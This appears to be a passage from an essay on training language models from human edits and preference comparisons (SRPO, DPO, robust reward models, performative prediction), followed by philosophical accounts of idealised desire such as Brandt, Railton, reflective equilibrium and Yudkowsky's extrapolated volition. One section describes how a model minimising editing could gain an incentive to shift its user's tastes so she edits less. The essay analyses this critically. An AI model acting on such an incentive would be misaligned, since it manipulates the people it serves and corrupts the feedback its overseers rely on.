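In coactive learning and in the Stackelberg method, the revisions always respond to the current model's drafts, as DAgger requires. SRPO and the methods of Misra and colleagues learn from a fixed log, so developers would have to collect new edits after each round of training to get the same protection. That could take a lot of human work, because the number of rounds in the proof grows roughly in proportion to uT. And ε may stay high if the situations the learner gets into are too strange or varied for any available model to learn the right responses.

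### Whose drafts people compared

Preference data consists of comparisons between outputs from some sampling policy, μ. Choi and colleagues argue that the solutions of DPO and IPO depend on μ but that SRPO's does not.

The example has three possible answers. Of the people asked, 70% prefer y₂ to y₀ and 75% prefer y₂ to y₁, so neither alternative beats y₂. Between the other two, 99% prefer y₀ to y₁.

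DPO and IPO in effect rank answers by how often they win against answers drawn from μ. If μ produces all three equally often, y₂ wins 65% of the time on average and y₀ wins 60%, counting a tie as half a win. Now suppose μ produces y₁ 70% of the time and the others 15% each. The average for y₀ becomes

0.15 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.81,

while the average for y₂ is only 0.71. Most of the comparisons now involve a weak answer that y₀ beats more decisively than y₂ does, so y₀ comes out on top even though most people prefer y₂ to it.

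Choi and colleagues generated 10,000 comparisons from each version of μ and trained DPO, IPO and SRPO on them. With even sampling, all three methods favoured y₂. With skewed sampling, DPO and IPO switched to y₀, but SRPO's solution hardly changed.

Preference cycles make reward models sensitive to the data in a similar way. Pásztor and colleagues note that if majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward model trained without comparisons of A and C will rank A first. Leaving out the comparisons of A and B instead would put B first.

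SRPO's formula contains the reference reviser, q_ref, but not μ. In the experiment, this reviser was equally likely to propose each of the three answers, whatever draft it received. Choi and colleagues didn't test a reviser with unequal probabilities, but we can calculate the result from the earlier formula for Z*, which is lower for drafts that are harder to improve. The table uses β = 1, as in the experiment, and a reference writer that produces each answer equally often.

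| Answer | Z*, even reviser | Writer's share | Z*, reviser that proposes y₁ 70% of the time | Writer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 1.56 | 35.5% | 1.26 | 38.4% |
| y₁ | 2.15 | 25.7% | 1.88 | 25.8% |
| y₂ | 1.43 | 38.8% | 1.35 | 35.8% |

With the second reviser, y₀ wins again. A reviser that usually proposes y₁ rarely improves on y₀, so y₀ counts as the hardest answer to improve under the formula. The result now depends on the reviser instead of the data. When β is large, SRPO's solution is almost the same as IPO's with q_ref in place of μ.

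A smaller β lets the trained reviser differ more from the reference reviser. In this example, y₂ becomes the most likely answer again once β falls below about 0.37, and at β = 0.1 the writer produces it 84% of the time.

Moving the dependence from μ to the reference reviser may still be useful, because developers choose the reviser but often have little control over the preference data. But the reviser is usually the starting model with a draft added to its prompt, and nobody can list everything it might propose. The independence from μ is also exact only with unlimited data and a model that can fit every preference. Otherwise, training will best fit the most common comparisons, which μ determines.

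### Prompts from a new source

Choi and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompts change. They trained LLaMA-7B models on comparisons of Reddit summaries, then had them summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. After five revisions, the SRPO model won 90% of these comparisons, 15 percentage points more than the DPO model. Its lead was larger than on Reddit posts.

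Independence from μ doesn't explain this result, because it concerns which answers to a given prompt appear in the data, and here the prompts are new. The 90% may also overstate the quality of the SRPO model's summaries, because judges often like longer, more detailed ones. In the examples the paper prints, the model's summaries tend to be longer and more detailed than the human ones, which are single sentences. This matters less for the comparison with DPO, whose summaries are also fairly long.

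In one of those examples, the article is about a petition over items removed from graves in Wales. The SRPO model summarises it sensibly, but the summaries listed for DPO and IPO describe a court case about speeding points. Either both models failed completely on this article or the paper prints the wrong summaries.

These models are familiar with summarising, though not with news articles. A reviser may do worse when success depends on something it hasn't learned to improve. For example, the Follower described earlier made answers more attractive but less likely to meet exact instructions.

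Models that judge outputs have the same difficulty. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained a reward model on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, where it picked the better of two answers. It was right 96.5% of the time on ordinary chat, 66.8% on reasoning and only 45.0% on harder chat questions, which is worse than guessing. Developers who tested it only on ordinary chat would have missed these weaknesses. The model had 2 billion parameters, and the best current judges would probably do much better.

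Mandal and colleagues try to prevent such failures by training for the worst case. Their method minimises the loss on the least favourable dataset within a distance ρ of the training data. In practice, it changes how much each comparison counts. In a batch of ten, each comparison normally has a weight of 0.1. With ρ = 0.2, the method can drop the two comparisons the model handles best and give their weight to the one it handles worst, which then counts three times as much as usual.

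| Allowed shift ρ | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

The best average is only 0.6 points above standard training, which is about the size of the random variation between runs. Reasoning improved more, but accuracy fell on hard chat, which was already the weakest category. In a separate breakdown from a single run, most of the gain in reasoning came from one of seven groups of problems. When ρ is 1, the method can put all the weight on the worst comparison in each batch. Some of those comparisons are probably mislabelled, which would help explain the collapse.

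A version of the method for DPO did better. With ρ = 0.4, accuracy on a set of unfamiliar conversations rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. Accuracy on data like the training data also rose, from 60.9% to 62.2%, so some of the benefit may come simply from putting more emphasis on difficult examples.

### A new editor with the same tastes

When the manager leaves, her successor will edit the model's drafts. Misra and colleagues tested a mild version of this change. They trained their models on edits by Qwen 3 32B, which played the user, then had Llama 3.3 70B edit the drafts instead.

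The methods that had worked before still worked with a new user. For summaries, the combined loss trained on the strong user's edits reduced editing by 78% with either user, compared with the untrained model. Fine-tuning reduced it by 43% with the original user and 42% with the new one. The new user edited the untrained model's drafts less, so percentages are a fairer comparison here than raw edit distances.

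However, both simulated users had the same hidden preferences, so the test changed only the editor. Misra and colleagues say this can be realistic because an organisation's rules may lead its people to share preferences. But the test doesn't measure how the model would do if the successor wanted chatty emails where the manager wanted formal ones. The researchers' method of choosing among several trained models as edits come in wouldn't help much in that case, since all of those models would have learned from the manager's edits.

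Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, guard against errors and changes in preferences alone. They argue that methods like that of Mandal and colleagues, by preparing for every possible shift in prompts and responses too, make training overly cautious. If a share q of people prefer one response and the model already leans towards it, their method trains the model as if the share were only

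q − √(ρ · q · (1 − q)),

or zero if this is negative. With ρ = 0.1, a majority of 60% counts as about 45%, while one of 95% still counts as 88%. The model therefore learns to be less confident where people are divided, which makes sense if a small change in the population could reverse the majority.

Kim and colleagues report that the method works better with noisy preferences than ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions. But their benchmark adds noise by flipping preferences at random, which shrinks majorities without reversing any unless more than half the labels are flipped. A new group of people, however, might consistently prefer the opposite.

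The method also requires data on how divided people are. If q is 0 or 1, as it is when only one person has judged a pair, the adjustment disappears. Most edits have only one judge, because a single user revises the draft once. Developers could treat each edit as a 90% preference instead of a certain one, but the adjustment would then be the same for every edit, whether or not other people would have agreed with it.

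### From a population to one person

Even if the population stays the same, a model trained on everyone's preferences usually has to satisfy one person at a time. In the three-response cycle described earlier, the Follower reaches any user's favourite within three tries. Pásztor and colleagues calculate that if the three types of people are equally common, two tries are enough 67% of the time. Two draws from the Nash mix are enough 56% of the time, because the second can repeat the first.

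The advantage comes entirely from never repeating a response. Showing the three responses in any fixed order would do equally well.

If the types aren't equally common, a fixed order can do better. In the earlier example, A is the favourite of 40% of people, B of 35% and C of 25%. The Leader starts with A and the Follower replaces it with C, so two tries satisfy 65% of people. Showing A and then B would satisfy 75%. The Follower picks C because most people in the whole population prefer it to A, but most of the people who reject A like B best.

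Revision does not help people with minority preferences when there is an unbeatable response. Suppose 60% of people prefer a formal email and 40% a friendly one. Without a KL penalty, the Leader writes the formal email and the Follower leaves it formal, however many times the user rejects it. The 40% never see a friendly email unless they can tell the reviser what is wrong.

### When the drafts change the reviser

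Reading the model's drafts may also change the manager's taste. Suppose we score emails from 0 for plain to 1 for ornate. She likes emails at 0.2 and the model writes them at 0.8. After a month with the model, her taste has moved halfway towards its drafts, to 0.5. If developers now retrain the model to match her edits, it will write at 0.5 and she will send its emails unchanged. If they never retrain it, her taste may keep moving until she accepts emails at 0.8, and she will stop editing although the model hasn't improved.

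Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions change what they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They also mention that recommendations shape people's preferences. They write D(θ) for the data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces:

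θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

Retraining such a model on its own data returns the same model, so it is a fixed point of retraining. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, compares these stable points to echo chambers because the data collected under such a model gives no reason to change it, even if a better one exists.

Retraining leads to a single stable model if the data responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is well behaved. Otherwise there may be no stable model. In one of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Something similar could happen if the manager disliked any style that her clients had learned to recognise as the model's. (*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026)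 extends the definition to mixtures of models, much as a mix of drafts can be stable when single drafts are not.)

A stable model can also be the worst one available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In a version of their example with specific numbers, a model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, and its loss is −θz + θ²/2. Deploying the model changes z to 0.75θ. For any fixed z, the best θ is z itself, so retraining moves a model that starts at 1 to 0.75, then 0.56, and on toward 0. But once we include the model's effect on z, the loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst model.

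Miller and colleagues recommend learning how the world responds to the model and then minimising the loss with that response included. This makes sense for an election forecast but would be risky for a model that learns from edits, as another example from Perdomo and colleagues suggests. A model predicts the result of a biased coin, and a confident prediction biases the coin further in the same direction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model gives heads a 75% chance, which is correct. The model with the lowest average error gives heads 83%, although the true chance is then only 77%. Exaggerating lowers its average error by making the coin more predictable.

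If the loss is the amount of editing, a model trained in this way could lower its loss by making the manager easier to satisfy. This would give it an incentive to change her tastes, whereas a model that developers simply retrain on her latest edits changes them only as a side effect. Training for the worst case doesn't remove this incentive, because it prepares a model for shifts up to a certain size, whatever their cause, and doesn't penalise the model for causing them.

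Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data whenever it is used. This assumption fits cases where the model's influence on people is temporary. Suppose the manager's taste is always halfway between her original 0.2 and the current drafts. Repeated retraining then takes the model from 0.8 to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.275, and eventually back to 0.2. In the opening example, she kept her new taste, so she and the model both stopped at 0.5. The drafts changed her taste by the same amount at first in both cases, but the change lasted only in the opening example.

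The edit log looks much the same whether the model has learned the manager's taste or she has got used to the model's. To tell which, developers could save some of the original drafts and ask her to edit them again a year later. If she leaves alone sentences she used to change, her standards may have moved, or she may just be editing less carefully. To check, they could plant a few obvious faults in the old drafts, or compare emails she writes without help at the start and end of the year.

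The papers on performative prediction discussed here don't test people who edit text. Baumler and colleagues' study of people editing AI drafts comes closer, but it wasn't designed to measure whether months of reading such drafts changes what people like.

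## Whose corrections should decide what is good?

A manager may leave an email unchanged in December that she would have edited in January, and her edits don't show which judgment was better. To say whether her taste improved, we need a standard other than her edits. Philosophers have the same problem with desires, because people often want things out of ignorance, habit or bad temper. A common answer is that something is good for a person if she would want it under better conditions. This treats her actual desire as a draft and the person she would be under those conditions as its reviser.

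### Desires that survive the facts

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that a person can apply to her own desires alone. Under this test, a desire is rational if she would still have it after the relevant facts and logic had influenced her as much as they could. She repeatedly and vividly brings the available facts to mind at times when they could affect what she wants. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy and described it as value-free reflection, since nobody tells her what she ought to want.

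Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was a child, and she has disliked dogs ever since. If the dislike fades when she keeps reminding herself how rarely dogs bite, it was irrational. If it remains however often she does this, it passes the test.

But a desire might survive only because it took hold so early that nothing can shift it. Brandt could mean that any desire that survives is rational, whatever the reason. Or he could mean that a desire survives because the person recognises that it is rational, but then something other than survival must make it rational. The definition of a good output can also be read in these two ways. If being left unchanged is what makes an email good, the reviser can't be wrong, and an email she sent because she stopped reading is as good as any other she left unchanged. If being left unchanged is only evidence of quality, developers can test the reviser for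 mistakes, but they need another standard for what counts as a mistake.

Bad desires, such as the wish to blame an innocent supplier in the earlier example, can also pass the test because they don't always rest on a factual mistake.

David Velleman objects that there is no single way to expose someone to the facts. The same fact can reach a person as a number, a sentence or a picture, and each may affect her differently. The manager might shrug at "seven days late" but apologise at length after seeing a photograph of the client's empty shelves. Asking for the most vivid version doesn't settle which one to show her, because a photograph of her own exhausted warehouse staff would be just as vivid and might have the opposite effect.

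One reply is to count only the desires that survive every fair way of presenting the facts. But this gives no answer when people's desires depend on which fair presentation they see, and somebody still has to decide which presentations are fair. For outputs, developers can at least measure how much the problem matters by giving a reviewer the same draft email several times, with the same facts in different forms, and checking whether her edits change. If they do, whoever designed the way she sees those facts has helped decide what counts as a good email.

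### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton and Michael Smith have an adviser do the revising, who is the person being advised but with more knowledge and better reasoning. In Railton's 1986 version, what is good for someone is what this adviser would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

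The adviser has to consider the actual person's situation, which may differ a lot from the adviser's own. Smith discusses a squash player who has just lost badly and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A calm, rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the angry player to leave the court, because he might hit his opponent if he went near him.

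The same difference affects how developers use a stronger reviser. A lawyer writing to a client about a late delivery might offer to discuss liability by phone, since she can handle that call, but she would delete the same offer from the manager's email. A model trained to imitate the lawyer's own emails would learn to make the offer, while one trained on her corrections to the manager's drafts would learn to leave it out.

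Smith also holds that fully rational people would all come to want the same things for someone in a given situation. If he is right, the choice of reviser matters less, because any two revisers would agree once they were rational enough. Railton's account doesn't need this agreement, so two people's advisers can want quite different things for them.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that an adviser may stop caring about what the person cares about. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends. If the person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

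This objection applies to a stronger reviser. A reviser with far more sympathy than the manager might add three sentences of concern to her email that she might find embarrassing and false. Her version was a poor output by the reviser's standard, but it isn't obvious why that standard should have authority over her. In a more extreme case raised by David Sobel, a perfectly informed adviser might see an ordinary person's life as we see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

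In a related argument, Rosati holds that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that a person's ideals are among her motives. This reply helps only if the tactless friend wishes she were kinder, because then the empathetic adviser speaks for something she already cares about.

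### Whether one adviser could compare every life

An adviser who tells people how to live also has to know what the alternatives are like. Sobel argues that a person can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that one experience can prevent another. Someone who has been a film star can't then find out what village life is like for a person who has known nothing else. If we erased the adviser's memory after each life and restored all the memories at the end, she would have many conflicting outlooks at once and might be unable to judge between them.

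Rosati doubts that the idea of such an adviser makes sense. Choosing between a life of close attention to others and one of determined insensitivity means developing some of a person's capacities and stifling others, whereas choosing between two flavours of ice cream leaves her tastes as they were. As Norlin explains the argument, anyone able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

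Norlin thinks this shows the adviser is hard to imagine but not impossible. He also points out that the objections apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options. An account based on what the person could know would avoid these objections, and Rosati might accept it. Other philosophers have gone further and argued that theories of well-being should stop appealing to what people would want under improved conditions and return to what they actually want.

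A reviser can correct most outputs, such as an email with the wrong date, without having lived several kinds of life. But suppose a user asks a model whether to give up her job to look after her father. A reviser who is happy as a carer may leave "yes" unchanged, and one who is happy in her career may leave "no". We could say that neither life is better, so both answers are good. Or we could look for an answer that both revisers would leave unchanged, such as a frank description of what each life is like. They might also leave an evasive answer unchanged, so we would still have to check that the description was useful.

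### Revising the standard as well

In the accounts so far, the conditions that define the adviser stay fixed while the person's desires change. Reflective equilibrium lets those conditions change too. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace the method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference before Rawls named it and brought it into ethics. Goodman held that we give up a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change.

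Suppose the manager believes that clients should always hear the true cause of a delay. She then reads a draft email explaining that the driver has had a mental breakdown, and judges that it should leave this out. She can keep the principle and send the email, or keep the judgment and change the principle to allow for people's privacy. She continues making such adjustments until her principles and judgments no longer conflict. The judgments can be about general matters as well as single cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality".

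The method long remained vague about how to choose which side to change. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure that a computer can run. An agent has a set of commitments C, the sentences she accepts on some topic, and a theory T, a consistent set of principles. The model gives each pair a score:

Z = α_A · account + α_S · systematicity + α_F · faithfulness.

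Account measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is high if a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness falls when the agent drops or denies commitments she started with, but not when she adds new ones. The three weights α add up to 1.

The agent keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score. She then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The process always stops, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many pairs to try. But it can stop below the highest score overall, called the global optimum. The table gives invented scores for two of the manager's possible principles and two sets of judgments about her emails.

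| | Always explain the cause | Say only what helps the client plan |
|---|---|---|
| Her current judgments | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Her revised judgments | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Her current judgments and the principle "explain the cause" are each the best choice given the other, so she stops at 0.70. To reach 0.90 she would have to change both at once, which the procedure doesn't allow. The formal email had the same problem, since no small edit could improve it.

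Beisbart and colleagues therefore count a stopping point as a reflective equilibrium only if the theory and commitments are consistent with each other and together form a global optimum. In a *full* equilibrium, the theory must also imply every commitment and nothing else.

They prove that the process always finds a global optimum if α_A is 0 or 1, but neither case is reassuring. At 0, nothing ties the theory to the commitments, so the agent can perfect each separately. At 1, only the match between them counts, so she can score perfectly by adopting whatever her first theory implies and dropping every commitment that conflicts with it. Agreement between principles and judgments is therefore easy to achieve, and worth little unless something also holds the agent to what she believed at the start.

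The 2021 paper leaves open when the process succeeds between these extremes. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes a later project that ran four versions of the model with many different weights and starting commitments to test how well they reached global optima. The method can't have a single success rate, because the result at the extremes shows that success depends on the weights.

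The starting point also matters, even when the process finds the optimum. The score rewards faithfulness to the initial commitments, so two people who start with different views can have different optima. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used another model, in which each person was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and still found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. A reviser who had reached equilibrium would have consistent reasons for her edits, but another reviser might have equally consistent reasons for undoing them.

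### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies these ideas to a powerful AI acting for all of humanity. It begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his volition is B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, lived up to their own ideals and had spent longer growing up together, to the extent that those wishes agreed.

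Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. *Spread* is high if it could lead to several results. *Muddle* is high if the person's wishes contradict each other, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. It is short if the manager would accept an edit as soon as she heard that the client had cancelled, and long if she would not understand the edit.

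One partial answer to Rosati's worry about alien advisers is to give their advice less weight the more they differ from our present selves. Yudkowsky says that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. He allows an AI to go further, but suggests that it should give more weight to warnings from distant future selves than to their instructions. If those selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecake we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop or ask for help instead of guessing.

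Yudkowsky did not want to fix all these rules in advance, and he takes some of them back in the same essay. The extrapolation is only an "initial dynamic", a first procedure whose main task is to work out what procedure people would want in its place, so it is in effect a reviser that can rewrite itself. He accepts that different first procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind which we get, as long as the result is a nice place to live.

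Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. He worries that a judge with present-day values might reject a good future, just as people from 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, including by things we regard as moral progress, such as interracial marriage. If we educated the judge until she could accept such a future, she might no longer be able to notice a mistake in her education. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the plan would need such a judge.

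*What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species and finding what has the most coherent support among them. If Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model is any guide, there could be a great many equilibria, and they might have very little in common. But the model's agents are far simpler than people, and people who disagree about most things may still agree on what to avoid.

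### When two idealisations disagree

Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that there may be no fact about which improved version of a person is the right one. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, but can't explain why in terms he would understand. Carlsmith would rather have a field of happy puppies. The improved version may have seen something precious that he can't see, or its tastes may just have become alien to his.

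A novel could raise the same problem. Suppose it contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Full information seems to include the novel, so whether her altruism survives depends on whether we treat reading it as learning or as damage. The order in which she reads things might also matter.

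Carlsmith considers three places to look for the right procedure for reflection. The first is the world, but if facts alone can't determine what a person should want, even a complete set of them won't determine how she should settle her conflicting wishes. The second is her present opinion of how she ought to reflect, but she may be conflicted about that too, and this approach implies that she can't be wrong. The third is how an improved version of her would want to reflect, which assumes that we already know how to improve her. The improved version's approval of the process that produced her isn't enough, because a successfully brainwashed person would also approve of the brainwashing.

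He thinks improved selves are still useful guides, because their agreement can rule things out. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks. Where the improved selves disagree, he thinks a person has to choose which of them to listen to, and that in choosing she partly creates her values instead of discovering them.

### Choosing a reviser already takes a judgment

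All these accounts require some idea of what counts as improvement before the revising starts. Brandt's account requires a standard for which presentations of the facts are fair, the model of reflective equilibrium requires weights, and Yudkowsky's account requires an initial procedure. Even HCH, which idealises Hugh by letting him consult copies of himself, rests on the assumption that he needs more thinking of the kind he already does.

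Some would say the definition fails to explain what makes an output good, because we have to decide that before we can choose a reviser. Suppose one candidate to revise the manager's emails values candour most and the other values tact most. Both have reflected carefully, and each considers the other the worse editor. If we pick the candid one because candour matters more, we have already decided what a good email is, and the reviser only applies our decision. If we ask a third person to pick, we face the same problem in choosing that person.

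The opposite view is that people deal with this circle all the time. Patients choose doctors without knowing medicine, and writers choose editors who know things they don't. The manager doesn't need a theory of good emails to see that one of the two editors keeps missing wrong dates. Goodman admitted that justifying rules by inferences and inferences by rules was circular, but called the circle virtuous. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that his first procedure has to be good enough to start with, because nobody can begin from nothing.

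The manager could also go in small steps. She might trust herself after a night's sleep more than herself at midnight, and let the rested version choose the next improvement. She can then understand each choice when she makes it. But small changes can add up. If each new reviser keeps 95% of the previous one's judgments, and lost judgments never come back, only about 36% of the original judgments remain after 20 steps. She could limit this by comparing each new reviser with her original self as well as with the last one, but she would then have the Last Judge's problem of rejecting real improvements.

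The circularity matters more when plausible revisers disagree more. Nearly all of them would correct a wrong delivery date, so for that edit it hardly matters which one we choose. They would agree less about the apology, and perhaps not at all about whether a user should give up her job for her father. In those cases, calling one reviser "stronger" doesn't settle whose corrections should count. Somebody has to choose a reviser, and should be able to change that choice if the corrections turn out badly by standards that people other than the reviser can apply.
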